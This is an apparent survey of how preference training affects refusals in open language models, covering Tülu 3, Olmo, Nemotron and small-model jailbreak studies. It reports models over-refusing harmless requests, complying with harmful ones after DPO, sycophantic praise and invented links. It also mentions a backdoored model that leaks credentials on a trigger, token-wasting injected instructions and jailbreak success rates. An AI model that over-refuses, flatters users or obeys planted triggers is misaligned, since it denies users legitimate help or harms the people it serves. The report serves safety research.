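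A different judge would probably not have helped either. Lambert and colleagues had five judge models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' safety scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. Changing the rubric or the pool of responses therefore looks more promising than changing the judge.

Tülu 3 also uses a variant of DPO that divides each response's change in log-probability by its length:

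$$m = \beta \left[ \frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|} \right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\beta$ is 5. The variant is meant to counter the preference of people and judge models for long answers. It also changes how training affects refusals. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected refusal has 30, each token of the refusal gets ten times the weight of a token in the answer, whereas ordinary DPO would weight them equally. This might help a model unlearn short refusals quickly, but it would also speed up learning when the refusal is the chosen response.

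### Safety after each stage

Ai2's safety average is the share of prompts that a model handles correctly, averaged over six tests. On two of them, this includes answering harmless prompts. WildGuard, a classifier that Ai2 helped to develop, decides whether each response is a refusal. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
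|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.2 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

The average failure rate rose from 6.9% after SFT to 14.5% at the end of training, and DPO caused most of the increase. Most of the losses were on disguised requests. The score fell by 26 points on Do Anything Now, a set of well-known jailbreaks, compared with less than 4 on HarmBench. The score on XSTest, where most prompts are safe, improved slightly, so some of the lost refusals may have been unnecessary.

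The final model still did much better than Meta's own assistant, which was built from the same base model. The comparison favors Ai2 because two of its training sets come from the same projects as WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, although Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests.

DPO also lowered the average safety scores of the larger Tülu models, from 94.4 to 89.0 at 70 billion parameters and from 87.7 to 85.5 at 405 billion. RLVR then lowered the score slightly further at 70 billion and raised it slightly at 405 billion.

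Ai2 could see this decline and released the models anyway. How it chose between versions helps explain why. It picked the preference data that gave the highest average across twelve development scores, and the whole safety suite counted as one of those scores. The fall in safety during DPO lowered the average by about 0.5 points. In the same stage, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5, which raised the average by about 1.8 points. Ai2 also kept a second group of tests hidden until the end of development, but none of them measured safety.

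### Tracing lost refusals in OLMo 2

Ai2 also trains models from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Their preference pairs come from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4o is again the judge.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with some harmful requests it had refused before. For one version of a request to spread false information about a competitor, compliance rose from 0% to 95%. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model, so it isn't limited to small models.

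Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, traced this behavior to individual pairs. Its method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful prompts. Goodfire kept 150 that the model refused after SFT but sometimes answered after DPO.
2. For each of the 150, the researchers fed both responses, the refusal and the harmful answer, through the SFT model. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the refusal's average from the answer's.
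3. They averaged the 150 differences into one vector, the probe. Adding it to the SFT model's activations made that model comply too, which confirmed that the probe represents the behavior.
4. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from those of the chosen one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference points in the direction of the probe.
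5. They changed the top-ranked pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and measured harmful responses to 120 prompts from real conversations.

In symbols, with $a(y)$ for the average activations of response $y$, the score of pair $i$ is:

$$\text{score}_i = \cos(v, d_i), \qquad v = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{j=1}^{150} \big[ a(y_j^{\text{DPO}}) - a(y_j^{\text{SFT}}) \big], \qquad d_i = a(y_w) - a(y_l)$$

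A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model toward the new behavior, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it. The scores ranged from about −0.63 to 0.59.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Effect on math score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
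| Remove every pair with a response from four of the 20 models | 84% | None noticeable |

The first two changes affect only 8% of the pairs. The third probably affects many more, since removing four of the 20 models would eliminate about 37% of the pairs if all the models had contributed equally. Goodfire also tried several ways of choosing the four models, each of which picked a different group, and 84% is the best result. Removing or swapping pairs slightly increased over-refusal.

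Goodfire compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how toxic each response was. The other, adapted from LESS, estimated each pair's influence from its gradient, the direction in which it would change the weights. Both beat the probe when Goodfire removed a few thousand pairs, but the probe did best when it removed 30,000. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

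### What counts as a mislabeled pair

Goodfire suggests that the data contains systematically mislabeled pairs, because swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs. The top-ranked examples are consistent with this, since each marks a refusal as worse than a compliant answer. But whether a label is wrong depends on the developer's policy. For example, one of the top five prompts asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would want the model to refuse and others would allow as satire.

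Pairs at the bottom of the ranking show the opposite fault. In one, a user asks for a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's TV show. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one writes the critique. Training on that pair encourages over-refusal. The dataset therefore encourages both too little refusal and too much, perhaps because the 20 models in the pool differ in when they refuse and the rubric gives GPT-4o no rule for choosing between a refusal and an answer.

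A developer should check the pairs against a written list of harms before swapping their labels. The probe finds pairs that resemble an unwanted change in behavior, but it can't determine which requests the model should refuse.

Any ranking of preference pairs also has a top and a bottom, so finding pairs that encourage compliance doesn't explain why they outweighed the pairs that encourage refusal. To explain that, researchers need to estimate the combined effect of the whole dataset. Two studies attempt this for Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3.

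### How Dolci differs from the earlier data

Dolci's preference set has about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two groups of 125,000 pairs each that make up most of it. In one group, a GPT model judges the responses, much as for Tülu 3. The other group needs no judge because the chosen response always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters.

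Ai2 calls this second approach delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that how useful a pair is depends mainly on the difference between its two responses, and less on how good either one is. A good model may gain nothing more from imitating Qwen3-32B's answers, but it can still learn from the contrast between those answers and much worse ones.

Delta learning assumes that the larger model's response is better. This is reasonable for a math problem but isn't guaranteed to hold for a harmful request. If Qwen3-32B complies with the request and Qwen3-0.6B refuses, the pair trains the model to comply, and no judge checks the pair for this error.

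After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically. Training on delta-learning pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. Repeating the comparison with harmful requests would show which type of pair weakens refusals more.

### Predicting changes in Olmo's values

Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Tülu 3's safety scores followed the same pattern.

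To measure values, they gave each checkpoint about 44,000 questions, each involving an implicit choice between two values, such as respecting intellectual property and giving users what they want. A judge model compared each answer with sample responses that favor or oppose each value. From these comparisons, they calculated a score for each of 265 values, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that turns preference pairs into rewards.

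They then tried to predict the changes during DPO without running DPO:

1. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one, as Goodfire did.
2. For each value, they found a direction in the activations from sample responses that express the value.
3. They took the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when the pair pushes the model toward the value, and averaged it over the dataset.
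4. They ranked the values by this average and compared the ranking with the changes they measured after DPO.

The rank correlation was 0.741, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. So the method predicts quite well which values will gain and which will lose, but not by how much.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change in values during DPO came from the model refusing less. For many values, the test's ideal response is a refusal, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of them. The method may therefore have detected this one change rather than dozens. A warning that a dataset will weaken refusals is still useful to developers doing safety training.

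Further experiments showed that the labels mattered. When the chosen and rejected responses were swapped in 16,000 Dolci pairs, DPO made the model safer. This change was larger than the one with the original labels, which suggests that the model's refusals were easier to reinforce than to weaken.

In a different test, DPO on the harmlessness half of the HH dataset made Olmo less safe. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but both were less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Developers who add old preference data to a model that already refuses well should therefore compare the chosen responses with the model's own, as well as with the rejected ones.

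### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire's second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), introduced a more detailed forecast that doesn't require researchers to choose the behaviors in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as apologies or religious texts.

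They began with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fed every chosen and rejected response through the model and recorded which features were active.
2. They grouped features that tend to occur together into response concepts.
3. They grouped preference pairs with similar concepts, regardless of whether a concept appeared in the chosen or the rejected response.
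4. For each pair and concept, they calculated a score $u$, which is positive if the concept appears more in the chosen response and negative if it appears more in the rejected one.
5. They compared the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it:

$$\text{difference} = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_{\text{inside}}$ is a concept's average score among the pairs in one group, and $\bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$ is its average among all other pairs. As an invented example, suppose the concept is refusal and the group contains pairs about illegal weapons. If the average score is −0.30 in that group and 0.02 elsewhere, the difference is −0.32, and the forecast is that DPO will weaken refusals on that topic. Subtracting the outside average removes effects that apply to the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers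 discarded any result whose sign differed between two halves of the data.

To test the forecasts, they ran DPO and compared the features in the model's responses before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which makes separate forecasts for particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. It is less accurate partly because each kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. But it is more useful for studying over-refusal, because it can distinguish data that rewards refusing unsafe requests from data that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

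The test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how accurate the forecasts are for prompts from other sources. The method also requires an SFT model and a sparse autoencoder for that model, so it replaces only a trial run of DPO.

One forecast was that Dolci would make the model comply more with unsafe requests. Tests confirmed this for Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was trained on Tülu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the refusals it removed were over-refusals.

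The forecasts also revealed changes that developers would be unlikely to test for. After DPO, the model praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories, and it invented more web links when asked for resources on sensitive topics. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas by a pond and kill the fish. In the preference pairs involving this fan fiction, the rejected response was a refusal. Goodfire treats the change as unwanted, but many people would consider the fan fiction harmless and the refusal excessive.

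### Changing the training instead of the data

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of DPO without the loss of safety. The most consistent method was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \, s(x, y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the response expresses an unwanted concept, such as compliance with a harmful request, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a concept score of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a concept score of 0. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reduces the harmful answer's lead from 2 to 1, and setting $\lambda = 3$ puts the refusal ahead by 1.

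As the last case shows, a strong enough correction can make the model refuse harmful requests more than it did before DPO. Removing pairs can't do this, because it only prevents the model from learning something. In the four models, reward shaping generally increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability.

The researchers had less success with narrower behaviors, reliably reducing only the invented links, and those only in part. After they removed the questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, DPO still made the model more willing to write it. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar examples, and other DPO pairs may have reinforced what the model had already learned from them. A developer who finds a fault after DPO may therefore have to correct the SFT data as well.

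### What to expect in closed pipelines

Ai2 (2026) accepts the central finding that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. It attributes part of this to Dolci examples in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one discouraged the request. It also argues that Goodfire could trace the problem only because the individual pairs, the checkpoints and the training recipe are public. Both organizations have an interest in this story, since Ai2 promotes open models and Goodfire is building the method into a product. But Ai2 measured the decline in Tülu 3's safety scores in its own tests two years before that account.

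The same loss could happen in a closed pipeline that ranks responses mainly by how well they follow instructions. It appeared with the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 preference datasets and in two families of models, so it isn't limited to one training run. However, Ai2 produced all three datasets using related methods.

The companies discussed earlier have protections that would limit how much preference data weakens refusals. Apple's annotators grade harmlessness separately, Meta builds DPO pairs from harmful and borderline prompts, and Microsoft includes safety pairs in DPO. None of these protections rules out the problem. In the second round of DPO for Microsoft's Phi-4, about 95% of the pairs came from outside the safety data. If some of those pairs contained harmful requests, and a judge had ranked the responses for helpfulness alone, they could have worked against the safety pairs.

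These companies could check for the problem without Goodfire's tools by running the same safety tests before and after DPO. The tests would need to include disguised requests, since Tülu 3's safety scores fell little on direct ones. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because companies release only the finished model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores lower on Ai2's safety tests than Tülu 3 does, but without Meta's SFT checkpoint, nobody outside Meta can tell whether it was safer before DPO.

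## Training to a deployer's own list of harms

When GPT-4o ranked responses for Ai2, its instructions contained no rule about harm, and the models trained on those rankings refused less. A written list of harms can provide such a rule. The lists used for BeaverTails, Phi-3 and Llama 3 came from researchers or from the companies that built the models. A bank or hospital that downloads a model has its own risks and can train the model further to cover them.

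### The NVIDIA and Microsoft taxonomy

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, presents it as a shared taxonomy with tests and controls. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the taxonomy groups 30 types of risk into five categories. The categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the interaction between people and AI.

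BeaverTails covers some of the same harms as the enterprise taxonomy, such as privacy, discrimination and harmful content. But it has no category for employees who trust a model's answers too much, or for attackers who make a model waste computing time at the company's expense. Like Microsoft's earlier red-team categories, it mainly lists harmful text a model could write for a user. The enterprise taxonomy also covers harm to the company that runs the model.

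According to the guidance, the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. A model that drafts advertisements may need to refuse different requests from one that screens job applicants, even if their weights are identical. Apple applies the same principle when it writes a separate policy for each feature.

The guidance also advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking where a model file came from before testing what the model does. Someone may have altered the file, and fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does ordinary tasks. Markovic describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the input contained the trigger, the model disclosed a software project's credentials.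 A test of refusals would miss the backdoor unless one of its prompts contained the trigger.

On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools based on its work with Microsoft. It combines risk definitions, tests and post-training techniques, according to *助力AI管控* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A company can use it to test a model, train the model against the weaknesses found, and test again. This process resembles Microsoft's break-fix cycle, but the deployer can run it, starting from a published list. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on an additional safeguard that checks a model's activations for harmful intent.

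### Pairing each forbidden request with a legitimate twin

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and post-training, used the taxonomy to train several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) covers four risks on which open models did badly or for which no public test existed. Every test has two halves. One contains requests that the model should decline, and the other contains similar requests that it should fulfil. Scale AI illustrates the difference with these examples:

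| Risk | Request to decline | Similar legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | Explain how to cause an accident at a chemical plant, supposedly for a training exercise | Summarize public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant |
| AI profiling | Rank job candidates and flag those who are probably foreign-born | Rank job candidates by interview score |

In the first example, the user is an analyst at a defense agency whose network has no outside connection. No provider can filter the requests, so the model itself has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

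Like the contrasting prompts in XSTest, a twin shows whether the model is responding to the harm or only to the topic. If a model declines a share $a$ of the forbidden requests and completes a share $b$ of their twins, the share of pairs in which it gets both right lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\leq\; \text{pairs with both right} \;\leq\; \min(a, b)$$

If both shares are 60%, the model may handle as few as 20% of the pairs correctly. The two averages therefore may not show how often a model distinguishes the requests, unless at least one is close to 100%.

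Meta uses borderline prompts in both training and testing. Scale AI describes its twins as part of the tests, but its safety training data also includes borderline and harmless prompts.

### Two stages of training for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs about as much computation as a 3-billion-parameter model, but much more memory. Even at 4 bits each, its weights take up about 15 GB, too much for most phones. Lightning is outside the usual size range of small models, so its results are only a rough guide to what a 3-billion-parameter model would learn.

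Scale AI began with SFT on its Safety Calibration data, a collection of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from its red team. For the model's reasoning mode, which Scale AI calls "thinking", it then used open-weight models to generate synthetic tasks and examples of reasoning, and continued the training with DPO.

It measured the result with FORTRESS, its own test of risks to national security and public safety. FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts, often disguised, and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. A model gets a risk score on the dangerous prompts and an over-refusal score on the harmless ones, and lower is better for both.

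| Version of Lightning | Risk score, thinking off | Risk score, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Scale AI's training | 56.4 | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After SFT | – | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all training | 38.1 | 15.3 | 12.5% |

With thinking on, SFT lowered the risk score by 5 points without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The later training lowered the score by another 5.5 points, but it also raised the number of harmless prompts the model refused from 40 to about 62 out of 500.

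Whether these refusals are acceptable depends on the deployer. A company whose staff never ask about explosives or toxic gases would hardly notice them. The analyst who reads about chemical accidents every day would encounter them often and might prefer the version after SFT. Another option would be to add DPO pairs built from borderline prompts, as Meta does.

DPO may not have caused the extra refusals, because the later training also included the synthetic reasoning examples and Scale AI doesn't separate the effects of the two. But the outcome differs from that of Tülu 3, whose safety scores fell during DPO. The most likely reason is the data, since Ai2's judge rated responses for general quality, while Scale AI was training specifically for safety.

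Turning thinking on reduced risk more than any of this training did. It cut the original model's risk score from 56.4 to 25.8, while the model fully trained by Scale AI still scored 38.1 with thinking off. The training therefore doesn't make up for the safety lost when deployers turn thinking off to save time or battery. This is a good reason to use methods like EASE, which teach a small model to reason only about suspicious requests.

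Lightning's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, didn't drop. Scale AI also reports that the final risk score is better than those of many leading open and closed models. That comparison deserves some caution, because the same company wrote the test, built the training data and trained the model. Even if no test prompt appears in the training data, the company's ideas of a dangerous request probably shaped both the test and the data. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result, which *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) presents alongside an offer to customize open models for companies and government agencies.

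### Profiling, wasted tokens and overreliance

A model profiles people when it sorts or scores them by guessed traits, such as religion or national origin, instead of by relevant facts. Scale AI found no existing test for this and wrote one with 260 requests, each paired with a lawful version that leaves out the profiling. The test also includes tasks that only look like profiling, such as ranking candidates by exam score. Another part changes a name, a school or a stated trait in an otherwise identical file to see whether the model's decision changes.

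Scale AI trained a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, against profiling:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests declined at the first attempt | 8% | 59% |
| Lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Bolt now handled both requests correctly in at least 58.8% of the pairs, by the formula above. It had learned to recognize profiling without starting to refuse hiring requests in general. It declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas that the training data didn't include.

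The 8% at the start is perhaps the most useful number for a deployer. Bolt had already gone through NVIDIA's post-training and still did almost all the profiling it was asked to do. A company that relied on general safety scores could have used it on job applications without noticing the problem. Further training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, so a narrow gap can be cheap to reduce once someone has written a test for it. But after that training, Bolt still complied with 41% of the requests.

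Bolt has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active at a time, and Scale AI trained it with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that a small model would learn the same distinction or that preference pairs would work as well. The reinforcement learning method, group sequence policy optimization, has the model write several responses to each prompt and favors those that score better than the rest of the group. The training also made Bolt refuse slightly more harmless requests on one test and leave slightly more questions unanswered on a bias test.

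Two of the other risks have little to do with refusing a user. In one, attackers plant instructions in an email or a support ticket to make a model generate useless text and run up its owner's costs. After training, Bolt ignored 93% of such instructions, up from 47%, and the cost of running it on them fell by more than 70%. For the other, overreliance, Scale AI measured whether Lightning points out that a question lacks a necessary fact. Lightning did so 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with thinking off. Scale AI leaves closing this gap to future training.

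### KTO and toxicity in Singlish

Singlish is an English creole spoken in Singapore, with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Translated English safety data would miss many of its insults. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SEA-Lion on real Singlish from a local forum and from Singaporean communities on Reddit. SEA-Lion is an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages, with no prior explicit safety training. They placed each Singlish text in one of up to 21 templates that imitate a user's request.

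For unsafe prompts, Lim and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, and they used SEA-Lion's answers as the rejected responses. For safe prompts, they kept only SEA-Lion's answer. DPO couldn't learn from these safe prompts because it needs two responses to each prompt.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is a prompt with a single response, labeled good or bad. With equal weight on good and bad responses, the losses are:

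$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta [\Delta(y) - z_0]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta [z_0 - \Delta(y)]\big)$$

As in DPO, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 5$, a refusal labeled good has a loss of 0.27 if its log-probability has risen by 15. If it has risen by only 5, the loss is 0.5, the same as at the start of training, because the rise only equals $z_0$.

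KTO also weights difficult examples differently from DPO. In DPO, the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly get the most weight in the gradient. In KTO, an example gets the most weight when $\Delta(y)$ equals $z_0$, and less as $\Delta(y)$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but correctly labeled examples that are hard for the model may also have little effect on training.

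Lim and colleagues used 25,000 examples, half of them with safe prompts, and tested the models on another 25,000:

| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
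| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

KTO after SFT had a far lower over-refusal rate than DPO, mostly because of the harmless examples in its training data. Without them (last row), KTO refused even more safe prompts than DPO did. When every good response in the data is a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. A developer could give DPO the same information by pairing the good response to each safe prompt with a needless refusal as the rejected response. Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO after SFT beats DPO, but they didn't try this, so their results don't show that KTO is better when both methods can learn from the same prompts.

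SFT alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding KTO raised refusals of unsafe prompts by about one percentage point and lowered refusals of safe ones by 0.2 points. Without SFT, a model trained with KTO failed to refuse almost a quarter of unsafe prompts. Lim and colleagues connect this to a sudden jump in the divergence during training. The formula suggests that a jump in $z_0$ could make the bad responses look unlikely enough that the model stops learning from them. A modified version, KTO-S, made training more stable, but when it was used after SFT, the model refused 4.1% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% for ordinary KTO.

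The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the measured fall, from 50.5% to 8.7%, is an 83% reduction. The 8.7% figure may itself overstate the remaining toxicity. The same model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, so at least 8.3% of its responses must have been classed as both refusals and toxic. The toxicity classifier, which was built for Singlish, may be flagging refusals that mention the insult they were asked to repeat.

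The training also helped outside Singlish, cutting toxic responses on ToxiGen from 19.5% to 5.9%. The model's average score on general tests was about 3% lower than before. The low over-refusal rate is only somewhat reassuring, because the safe test prompts came from the same forums and templates as the training data and, unlike those in XSTest, weren't written to look dangerous.

### A medical assistant trained in cycles

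KTO suits models already in use because a reviewer usually sees one answer and can mark it good or bad without writing a better one. Researchers applied both KTO and DPO to medical assistants over several cycles of testing and training. The four models they used were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Meditron 8B, which specializes in medicine.

Deciding when to refuse is especially hard in medicine. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from someone planning to harm themselves, or from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. An assistant that refuses both leaves the parent without help in an emergency.

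The researchers tested the models on CARES-18K, a medical test of resistance to adversarial prompts. Scores for detecting harmful requests improved by up to 42%, so a developer may see a smaller gain. The gains also came with trade-offs in mistaken refusals, which differed between model families. With Phi-3, similar safety data also produced quite different refusal rates in three models.

Each cycle needs a judge for the new responses, and using the model itself takes the fewest resources. The researchers found that self-judgment was reliable in some conditions, while others required an external judge or one trained for the purpose. The risk of self-judgment grows with each cycle. If a model fails to detect a dangerous drug combination, it will label its own bad advice as good, and the next cycle will reinforce that advice.

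### Refusing part of a topic

A deployer's list often has to prohibit only some requests about a topic. For example, a bank may want its assistant to explain to compliance staff how criminals launder money, but not to design a laundering scheme. A category called "financial crime" is too broad to separate these requests. The training data needs examples of both allowed and prohibited requests, and those closest to the boundary are the most informative.

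*Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) proposes "boundary-aware self-distillation" as a way to control what a model refuses. Self-distillation trains a model on its own responses. This is useful for the permitted requests within a topic, where the model's usual answers are already what the deployer wants. Training on those answers should change the model's behavior little. The Singlish data used SEA-Lion's own answers to safe prompts in the same way.

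For forbidden requests, the model's usual answers may be what the deployer wants to stop, so the deployer needs an instruction, a filter or another model to produce a suitable refusal. The bank also has to decide which requests to forbid, and some will be hard to classify. A compliance officer who asks for a realistic laundering scheme to test the bank's controls has a legitimate purpose, but the answer would be equally useful to a criminal.

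## How safety-tuned small models hold up in outside tests

In Microsoft's own jailbreak tests, Phi-3-mini produced harmful content in about 12% of conversations. In a harder test by researchers at Zhejiang University, it fulfilled about a third of harmful requests on average but was still one of the safer small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters.

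### Fifty-nine models and 70 harmful requests

Wang and colleagues used 70 harmful requests, five in each of 14 categories from AI providers' usage policies. They sent the requests to each model directly and with 11 jailbreak methods. A classifier built on Llama 2 13B marked each response as safe or unsafe. In earlier work, this classifier had agreed with human judgments 93% of the time.

The attack success rate, averaged over the direct requests and the jailbreaks, was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models (61.0%). Without any jailbreak, 22 models (37.3%) fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. The Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 models did better, with average rates between 20% and 40%, as did Google's Gemma models.

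An average of 33% still allows a lot of misuse, because an attacker can pick whichever method works best. Phi-3-mini fulfilled only 14% of direct requests, but 87% with the most effective jailbreak.

The 61% figure applies to this collection of models, which does not represent the models people actually use. Three families, TinyLlama, H2O-Danube and SmolLM, make up 19 of the 59 models, and seven of those are successive versions of one TinyLlama model. The figure also depends on the list of harms, which includes political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, all of which many developers would not train a model to refuse. Success rates were above 50% for fraud, illegal activity and political lobbying, and below 35% for hate speech and health advice. With five requests per category, only large differences like these are meaningful.

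An earlier study, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), tested how 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters responded to direct requests from five public sets of harmful questions. The Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models generally fulfilled around 10% of the requests or less, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 21% and 27% for the two Llama 3.2 models. The studies used different questions and judge models, so the rates aren't comparable. Both found that TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama were among the weakest families.

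### What size explains

Across the 59 models, size had almost no relationship with the average attack success rate. The rank correlation was +0.11, so larger models were, if anything, slightly less safe. Comparisons within families, for which Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, give a more detailed picture:

| Model | Direct requests fulfilled | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
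| StableLM 2 Chat, 1.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12B | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |

The small StableLM model fulfilled 53 of the 70 direct requests, and the large one fulfilled 13. The large model's advantage was much smaller against jailbreaks, and under two of the 11 jailbreak methods it fulfilled more requests than the small one. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model was no safer on average than the 4-billion-parameter model. In the Llama 3.2 family, the smaller model was safer.

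One likely reason is that a jailbreak only works if the model can follow it. MobiLlama 0.5B fulfilled 53% of direct requests but only 1% of those an attacker spread over several turns. A second judge model often rated responses from such model families as largely unrelated to the request. More capable models avoid this failure. Higher scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, correlated with lower success rates for direct requests (−0.71) but higher ones for multi-turn attacks (+0.54).

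Low attack success rates in a small model can therefore be a sign of incompetence, but they aren't always. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test based on US criminal law, found that Gemma 2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of harmful requests, depending on the attack. When an attack succeeded, the model's answers were about as specific as those of larger models. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from useless answers, especially for the smallest models.

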